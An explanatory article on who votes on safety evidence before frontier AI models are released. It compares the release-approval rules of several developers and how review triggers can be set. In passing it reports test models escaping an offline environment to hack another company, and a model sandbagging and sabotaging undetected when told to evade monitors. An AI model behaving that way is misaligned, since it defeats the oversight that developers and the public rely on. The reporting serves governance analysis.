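# Board votes on safety evidence before a frontier AI model is released

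## What a release vote is and how the idea arose

A release vote is a decision by a designated group on whether the evidence of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model's safety is good enough for its developer to release it. The group may be the company's board of directors, a board committee, a group of executives or a panel of employees. These decisions concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking well-protected computer systems without human help, and then judge whether their protections are strong enough for public release. Published company policies often give that judgement to executives and leave the board to oversee or reverse it. A vote by directors on each model is only one possible arrangement, and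 readers can easily mistake a document describing a briefing or a review for evidence of such a vote.

### One model's path to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model. It planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

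*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, described the tests OpenAI had run since, some of which measured what the model could do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the answers to a public test may appear in a model's training data. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate expert-led exercise, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the highest level of dangerous ability in the company's policy.

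The rest of the work measured the protections around the model: how often it refused harmful requests, whether it stayed within the limits its operators set, and whether monitoring could stop it when it exceeded them. OpenAI concluded that these protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" and launched the model two days later.

After those tests end and before the launch, someone has to decide whether the results justify release. A release gate is a step that a model must pass before the developer makes it available outside the company, and the review body is the group that judges the evidence at the gate. OpenAI stated its conclusion about Astra as "we believe". Neither that post nor its launch-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), names the people who made the decision or mentions a vote.

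### The basic terms

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first piloted such a policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve had done so by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, so a review body at the other three would have no written rule for blocking a release.

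Most of the frameworks turn on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced two. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model at the Critical level could open routes to harm that have no precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

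- it can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

These definitions date from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which goes back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

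Crossing a threshold changes what the developer must show about its safeguards, the measures that reduce the chance of harm from a model. It does not by itself forbid release. Astra's safeguards included training the model to refuse, classifiers that look for abuse, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and limits on who could use its most advanced cyber functions. A review body has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. No single test measures it. In OpenAI's evaluations of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The residual risk may be lower than the remaining 8.5% suggests, because classifiers and monitoring may catch some of those requests, or higher, because attackers may find prompts that the testers never tried.

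A safety case brings such results together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It spells out the reasoning that a reader of test scores alone would have to supply, so critics can challenge a particular step. Other safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, use similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines concern permission to continue a training run, well before any decision about release.

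Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguished three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests a model inside sealed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. Under this scheme, a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so the review before release is the last of several.

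The earlier gates matter because a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it, when a body that meets only before public launch would not yet have met. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

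### Boards, committees and panels

A company's board of directors has ultimate authority over its management. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, so it can also overrule the chief executive's decision to launch a product. Most directors do not work at the company day to day, so they depend on its staff to tell them what the safety tests found.

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board has delegated a task. It has only the authority the board gives it, which may be limited to studying a matter and reporting back. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

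An internal panel consists of employees, usually people who know the tests firsthand. OpenAI has one too, the Safety Advisory Group. Members of an internal panel can question a result in a way that few directors could, but they work for the executives who want to launch. A group called a "committee" may be made up of either directors or employees.

In its November 2026 account, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations at each stage and that the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. OpenAI did not say that either group must approve a release.

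### Four powers over a release

Descriptions of these bodies often run together four powers. They come apart when one asks what happens if the body does nothing.

- To advise is to give a recommendation that someone else may reject. If the body is silent, the decision-maker goes ahead without it.
- To approve in advance is to hold a consent without which the release cannot happen. If the body is silent, the model stays inside the company.
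- To delay is to stop a release for a time, usually until the developer has dealt with a stated concern. If the body is silent, the release goes ahead on schedule.
- To reverse is to undo a decision that management has already made. If the body is silent, management's decision stands.

If people can only delay or reverse a release, those who object must learn of the launch in time, assemble a case and act. Only a requirement for advance approval puts the burden on the people who want to release. OpenAI released Astra two days after publishing its conclusion on the safeguards. On such a timetable, a power to delay is of little use unless its holders see the evidence well before the public does.

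A board's power to reverse a release decision also weakens once the model launches. Before launch, the board can use it to stop the release. Afterwards, the developer can still switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, anyone may have a copy and the board can no longer withdraw the model.

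People also confuse approving release rules with voting on a release. A committee may approve the criteria that every launch must meet and let executives decide whether a given model meets them. The committee has then approved the policy but may never have considered the particular model.

### How the idea arose

The public history begins with OpenAI. On 18 December 2023, a few weeks after its directors briefly ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman, the company published new guidelines. They allowed the board to hold back a model that management had deemed safe, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported. Management still made the ordinary release decisions, but the board could reverse them.

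On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) said would make recommendations to the full board. Six of the committee's nine original members worked for the company: Altman, who was also a director, and five technical and policy staff.

As a result of its own 90-day review, the committee became an independent oversight committee on 16 September 2024, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It and the full board gained the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee would approve a new framework with success criteria for launches. OpenAI did not list a requirement that the committee consent to each launch.

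Outside pressure followed in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization, a reorganisation of its ownership. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions meant to ensure that the company would prioritise safety.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted board oversight among other controls, though "oversight" is a looser term than any of the four powers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the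 safeguards around its testing and development of models, not over a release vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### What a vote on sufficiency has to settle

Whichever body decides whether the evidence is sufficient must know what use the evidence is meant to support. OpenAI gave the public a version of Astra that refuses much cyber work, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use its advanced cyber functions. The underlying model was the same, but public access rests on evidence that refusals and classifiers hold up against strangers, while restricted access rests on confidence in the people admitted. Deciding that the evidence is sufficient for one therefore doesn't settle whether it is sufficient for the other.

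The body also needs a rule for how strong the evidence must be before it may approve a release. OpenAI's phrase, "sufficiently minimize", leaves much to judgement. Much of the published evidence on Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions at odds with what its operators intended. This is good evidence of improvement, but it cannot show whether the risk is acceptable, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough, especially when it is also much more capable of doing harm.

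A review body also needs a rule for doubtful cases, because it can make two kinds of mistake. It can release a model that is not safe enough (false approval) or hold back one that is (false refusal). False refusal also does harm, since a model that can find software flaws can help defenders repair them. The rule determines which mistake the body would rather risk. OpenAI handled doubt about Astra differently at different stages. In August, it could not rule out a Critical capability and tightened its controls before it had a final answer. In September, it released the model while acknowledging a weakness in its monitoring. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI went ahead because these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade,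 and because Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A review body might accept those reasons, but it would need to have decided beforehand whether an open question of that kind counts against release.

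## Who holds the decision in the published safety frameworks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety frameworks give executives the power to approve a release. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision and Anthropic's board is told of it afterwards, but neither company asks its directors to approve each launch. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to requiring a vote on whether the safety evidence is sufficient, though the body that must approve the release need not be a board of directors.

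### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), the chief executive makes the final decision on releasing a model. Staff first run automated tests on each model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If the group is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

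For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so the chief executive can release the model even if the group never finishes its review.

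The group does decide two narrower matters itself. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also determines whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, so it can bring a model into the process, although it cannot keep it there.

OpenAI does not call for a vote at any point. The group's chair makes the final decision when one is needed, so even the group's recommendation may not reflect the majority's view.

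The board is less directly involved in release decisions. OpenAI promises its Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the committee to see the reports, and leadership can launch without waiting for it. The 2025 framework does not repeat or withdraw the authority to delay a release that the committee and the board gained in September 2024, so readers need both the framework and the 2024 announcement to understand the board's powers.

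OpenAI's record-keeping also focuses on the advisory group. The company promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model. It made no similar promise to record what the board committee saw or concluded.

The executive who applies OpenAI's safety rules can also change them, unless the board steps in. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. It does not need board approval. Amendments to the framework also follow the ordinary procedure, in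 which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides.

OpenAI did not name the team that writes the two reports, so a reorganisation can change who prepares the evidence without changing the framework. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

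### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework in August 2026. The Free Press Journal reported that the changes included stronger monitoring throughout development, safeguards built in earlier, tougher protections for scaling up the later phases of training, and more computing power for studying how models reason. It did not report any change to who decides on a release.

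OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 framework. When it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, its post still linked to the announcement of that framework, which contained no safeguards standard for a Critical model. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI described the safeguards it required for Astra in the post. The framework did not reserve setting the standard for the board, so leadership was left to fill its most consequential gap under the ordinary procedure.

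In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the similarly named Preparedness Framework, which the company said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope, so the new wording could indicate how the framework is being rewritten. If the new framework also uses "may", OpenAI could release a model without a recommendation from the group and without invoking the clause against filibusters. The November statement may equally be a loose summary of unchanged rules.

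### Anthropic

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. This description is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic's process begins with a Risk Report, in which company experts assess the dangers of its models and the strength of its safeguards. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic has not specified what happens if the two disagree.

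The two officers have to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved it, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The Trust is a separate body that advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic requires the officers to send the papers "promptly" but does not require them to wait for a reply.

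The timing is even looser for a single model, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the board to approve that analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, and the Trust receives regular briefings. The policy would therefore allow Anthropic to launch a model between reports without first sending the directors any papers about it.

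In one case, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer cannot proceed by themselves, and this exception is the closest either company's framework comes to a release vote by directors. It applies when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little to the danger other AI systems already pose. For example, the company might conclude that models like its own were very dangerous, but that stopping would achieve little because its competitors would carry on. If that reasoning played "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust would both have to approve the Risk Report explicitly.

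The protection this gives depends on who decides whether the argument has played a major role. Anthropic did not assign that decision specifically, but it made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The officer, one of the two people whose authority the exception limits, is therefore likely to decide whether it applies. The wording leaves room for judgement. Williams and Freund's commentary on the February 2026 edition, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, described the approval as necessary whenever a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. Under the July text, partial reliance on that argument only obliges the company to add further analysis to the report, and the board and the Trust must approve the decision only if the argument plays a major role.

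Even then, the directors would approve a report that may cover many models, and Anthropic has not specified how the board or the Trust should vote. The policy also doesn't give either body an express power to reverse an ordinary decision, so they would have to rely on the board's general authority over management and the Trust's power to choose directors. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 disclosed that the board also has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The July policy assigns the special approval to the full board and gives that committee no part in it.

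Outside review may also come too late to inform the directors. Where the policy calls for it, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days of receiving it. The company aims to have the review finished before the directors consider the report, but does not yet require this.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

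The February rewrite, version 3.0, changed the question that Anthropic's leaders must answer. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company compared each model with fixed capability thresholds. A model could go ahead under the existing protections if it was far enough from the next threshold. If it had crossed that threshold, the company had to put specified stronger safeguards in place, or reduce the risk by interim means until it could. Williams and Freund read the earlier policy as implying that Anthropic would pause development and deployment whenever it could not meet its own requirements, although the policy also had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not meet similar standards.

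Version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause. The company now has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. This gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer more discretion. Someone who objects to a release now has to argue that the officers struck the wrong balance, whereas under the old policy they could point to a missing safeguard.

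Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund mention another reason, which bears on who should decide. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The new policy reduces that incentive but creates another, to justify accepting a high risk by arguing that competitors are no better. The special approval by the board and the Trust is a check on that argument.

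Later revisions gave the Trust somewhat more power. Version 3.2, in force from 29 April 2026, allows it to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026), but the Trust still cannot stop an ordinary release.

The current policy also commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

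The strongest role of Anthropic's board is in amending the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. OpenAI's framework does not expressly give its board this control over the rules. Anthropic's directors do not, however, approve ordinary launches.

### Google DeepMind and four other developers

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires advance approval for models that reach one of its capability thresholds. The company may make such a model generally available only after the appropriate corporate governance body has found the safety case for that threshold adequate.

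The clause does not require a board vote. The framework does not specify which body is appropriate, and the examples it gives are internal councils, not committees of directors. It also does not specify how the body reaches its finding, so a formal vote, a consensus or a decision by the chair would all satisfy the clause.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 leaves the final decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Staff give them the test results and a recommendation, in which they must argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, assigns the decision to a leadership team that can approve the model, ask for more testing or demand further safeguards.

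Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, requires that any result above a critical threshold go to senior leaders, who must approve the safeguards before deployment. It does not explicitly require them to approve the release itself. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 makes designated "risk owners" on the staff responsible for particular risks, and its process does not center on a body that approves releases.

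These five developers' clauses date from 2025. Companies often revise such documents, so anyone relying on a clause should check the version in force on the model's release date.

| Developer and edition | Who prepares the recommendation | Who decides | What the board sees, and when | Can the board reverse the decision? | Is a vote prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group, from staff reports | Chief executive or a designee | Its committee has "visibility" and can require reports; no deadline | Yes | No |
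| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, in a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Decision, report and internal feedback, after the officers' approval | No express power | No; the special case requires approval but has no voting rule |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff, in a safety case | The "appropriate" governance body | No separate role for directors | Not stated | No; requires a finding that the safety case is adequate |
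| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, with test results | Executive officers or their delegates | No release decision assigned to the board | Not stated | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No release decision assigned to the board | Not stated | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The evaluation team | Senior leaders, who approve the safeguards | No release decision assigned to the board | Not stated | No |
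| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners on the staff | No approving body named | No release decision assigned to the board | Not stated | No |

A board may do more than its company's framework requires. Directors can ask for a briefing on any launch and adopt internal rules that the public never sees. The table covers only the commitments in each developer's framework.

### How to turn oversight into a gate

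It would not take much text to turn a board's right of review into a release gate. The framework would need a named body, a decision that must come before release, a rule that the model stays inside the company until that decision exists, and a record. A clause for OpenAI might read:

> The company may not release a model at or above the High threshold until the board's Safety and Security Committee has decided in writing that the safeguards are sufficient for the proposed release.

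Naming the body matters because a phrase such as "the appropriate body" lets management choose its reviewers after it has seen the results. Delegation raises the same problem. OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to make the decision, and a board committee with unrestricted power to delegate could let an executive consent on its behalf.

Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, the directors receive a good set of papers, including the internal criticism, but only after the two officers have decided. The directors would have a real decision to make if the papers arrived earlier and the officers had to wait for an answer. The clause requiring the directors' approval would also have to apply to the release of a model. Anthropic's special approval applies to a report that appears a few times a year, so Anthropic could release a model after the directors had approved one report and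 before they received the next.

OpenAI's rule against filibusters lets a launch proceed when its panel of employees stays silent, which is defensible because the panel only advises. If a committee's approval is required for release, its silence should block the release. If the committee were instead treated as agreeing when it had not objected within, say, ten days, busy directors could approve a release by missing an email, which would defeat the approval requirement.

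Without a record, nobody could later tell whether the committee had made a decision or only heard a presentation. The record should identify the model version, the kind of access proposed, the evidence the committee saw and any conditions it set. OpenAI already documents the reports and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, but it would have to extend the practice to its directors.

Two further provisions would keep the board vote requirement from failing in practice. The board must also control amendments to the framework, as it does at Anthropic, because management could otherwise remove the requirement whenever it became inconvenient. And the company needs to be able to tighten a safeguard on a released model, or withdraw the model, without waiting for a board meeting, so that the requirement doesn't delay changes that make the public safer.

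Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to sign off before the company deploys models above a certain capability level, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Anthropic has already accepted the principle of board sign-off for decisions that rely on marginal risk. The proposal would extend it to dangerous models regardless of how the company justifies releasing them.

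### One accountable executive or a decision by the board

One argument for leaving the decision to an executive is that the chief executive knows more than the directors, because he or she can question the testers every day and knows what else the company could do with the time. Another is that new models arrive quickly. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it could deploy better models more often than ever, since new reasoning methods can add capabilities without as much training. A board that had to approve every update would slow the company down or soon stop reading the documents it was given.

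Responsibility is also clearer when one person decides, because everyone knows whose decision it was if a release goes wrong. When a committee approves a release, each director can blame the others, and the chief executive can blame the committee. An executive can also allocate the resources the decision requires. At OpenAI, the same leadership accepts the residual risk and is responsible for resourcing the framework. The resources required are large. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

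Another argument for leaving the release decision to management is that directors can then review it more impartially. Directors who approved a release themselves have a reason to defend it later, when evidence of harm comes in.

The chief executive, however, has an interest in the outcome, being responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position while much of the residual risk falls on people outside the company. The evidence on a frontier model is usually open to more than one reading, and a person under pressure to launch will tend to find the favourable one more persuasive, even when acting in good faith. Anthropic's rules partly address this by barring its two officers from relying mainly on competitors' behaviour without the consent of the board and the Trust. But the officers still make other judgements alone under the same pressure, such as whether a model has crossed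 a threshold.

A power to reverse does little to counter that pressure, because directors would have to overturn an announced launch in open conflict with the chief executive. They can more easily refuse consent beforehand, when the launch date isn't yet public. A committee that must approve a release also has to ask for the evidence and go on record with its decision, whereas a committee that is merely allowed to review the release can let it pass without reading anything.

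The speed objection is much weaker if the board decides only a few cases. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it has already tested. The board could vote on the first release to reach a new threshold, or on one that relies on an untested kind of safeguard, and leave routine updates to executives.

Requiring consent from both the chief executive and the committee would also address the worry about blurred responsibility. The chief executive would sign a recommendation to release, and the committee would then accept or refuse it. Having signed, the chief executive could not shift the blame to the directors, who in turn could not claim that nobody had asked them. The directors would still have an interest in defending the decision, so someone else would have to investigate any failure.

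On balance, the argument favours having the board decide on the few releases where a mistake could cause severe and irreversible harm, and leaving the rest to the executive. The case for a board decision is weakest where directors know little about the technology or have the same financial stake in the launch as management. In those cases, requiring board approval would add delay and an appearance of scrutiny, but the executive would in practice still decide alone.

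## Which models and which changes must be reviewed

Developers usually keep changing a model after release. They train it further, connect it to new tools, open it to more customers and adjust which requests it refuses, often under the same name. A rule that a review body must approve "a model" before release therefore needs a trigger, a test for which of these changes must also go to that body.

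### Six kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to review every new model. A company can apply this rule without measuring anything, but which models get reviewed then depends on what the company chooses to call new.

A numerical alternative is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Some frameworks count effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, so a method that reaches the same result with half the computation doubles the effective compute. Developers can estimate compute before training ends, which gives early warning. But it is only a rough measure of danger, since two models with equal compute may differ greatly in hacking skill, for example, if one of them was trained on security problems.

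Measured capability is a more direct trigger for review. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, models go through automated tests before deployment, and the company sets in advance the scores at which a model may have reached a capability threshold. A low score can help rule that out, while a high score leads experts to look further because it does not prove that the model has reached the threshold. The weakness of this trigger is that scores depend on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting and supporting software may draw out more later.

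Some frameworks also use elapsed time as a trigger for review, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as its users learn to get more out of it. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports follow this principle.

New tools and wider access change what an unchanged model can do. A model that could only describe an attack on a server may be able to carry it out once it has a command line and an internet connection. Opening the model to the public also gives access to people the developer has not vetted.

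Safeguards can also weaken. A developer might relax a refusal that annoyed its customers, or someone outside the company might publish a working jailbreak. A rule that requires review only when the company changes something would not cover the jailbreak.

### Definitions in law and in company policy

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses both a compute threshold and a looser test for changes to a model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If a developer trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and later adds 0.3 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its actions, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

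Above that line, the size of an update no longer matters by itself. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The legislature did not define "substantially modified", but left each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to describe in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough. Two companies could therefore make the same update and lawfully reach different conclusions about whether it counts. A critic who thinks an update should have counted must first find out how the company defined the term.

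California's law defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and excludes giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation. The law also requires a large developer's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but does not define "extensively".

The European Union's approach has two levels. Developers can use its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who use it agree to run light checks, such as automated tests, at trigger points defined by, for example, "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and affordances are what its surroundings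 allow it to do, such as running code. The developer chooses the trigger points and must justify them. The Code does not set a multiple of compute at which a check is required.

The second level is a full assessment, in which the developer identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Developers must complete it at least before they place a model on the market. They must also deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one, when light checks, monitoring after release or serious incidents show the need. If outsiders discover a jailbreak, for example, the developer might have to assess the model again. The Code also gives weakened safeguards as an example of a reason to reassess the developer's whole framework, which the developer must otherwise do every 12 months. That reassessment covers the developer's rules,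 so a developer could complete it without reconsidering any particular release.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, fills in the numbers. It is a template for developers, and METR states that it does not represent its recommendations. A developer using it would run light checks:

- at each twofold increase in effective compute and after each phase of post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour;
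- before giving new teams access to the model, or giving the model new tools;
- before using the model to run significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

The developer would carry out a full assessment after any material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave, how the developer has configured it, or the assumptions behind accepting its risk. The developer would also reassess its most capable released models every six months. It could skip the six-month reassessment if nothing had changed, if it planned to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model was as safe as one it had already assessed.

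METR also quotes European Commission guidance that affects the "new model" trigger. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest phase of training. Whatever the developer builds on that run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". Giving the result a new name therefore does not make it a new model under this guidance. The duty to assess continues throughout the lifecycle, so a heavily retrained model must still be assessed even if it keeps its old name.

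The companies' own frameworks rely mostly on judgements of capability. Anthropic's calls for a separate analysis between Risk Reports when a model is "significantly more capable", a phrase open to interpretation, and OpenAI's leaves doubtful cases to its Safety Advisory Group. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that commitments on the timing of tests are common, with some tests due during training, some before deployment and some after it. These commitments are weaker than a commitment to submit the results to a body that can refuse the release.

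### How small steps can escape review

A numerical trigger works only if the framework also specifies which model the developer must measure from. Suppose a developer must hold a full review when effective compute has risen fourfold, and it then makes five updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.5. If the developer compares each update only with the one before it, it never has to hold a review. If it measures from the model it had before the first update, the fourth update triggers a review, because effective compute has by then risen about fivefold.

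| Update | Compute relative to its predecessor | Compute relative to the last fully reviewed model, if no review intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Third | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| Fifth | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |

If the developer compares each update with its predecessor, no update reaches the trigger, even though the fifth model has 7.6 times the effective compute of the one the body approved. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to evade review. If the developer instead compares each update with the last reviewed model, the fourth reaches the trigger, at 5.1 times the reviewed model's effective compute. Once the body reviews the fourth model, it becomes the new starting point, and the fifth update counts as a 1.5-fold increase.

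In general, if each update multiplies the compute by *r* and the trigger is a multiple *T*, the first update that needs review is number *n*, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which *r*ⁿ ≥ *T*. The third update in the example is still released without a full review, at 3.4 times the compute of the last reviewed model. Measuring from that model limits unreviewed growth to less than fourfold, and a developer that considers this too much needs a lower trigger. With a twofold trigger, the second update would go to the body for review.

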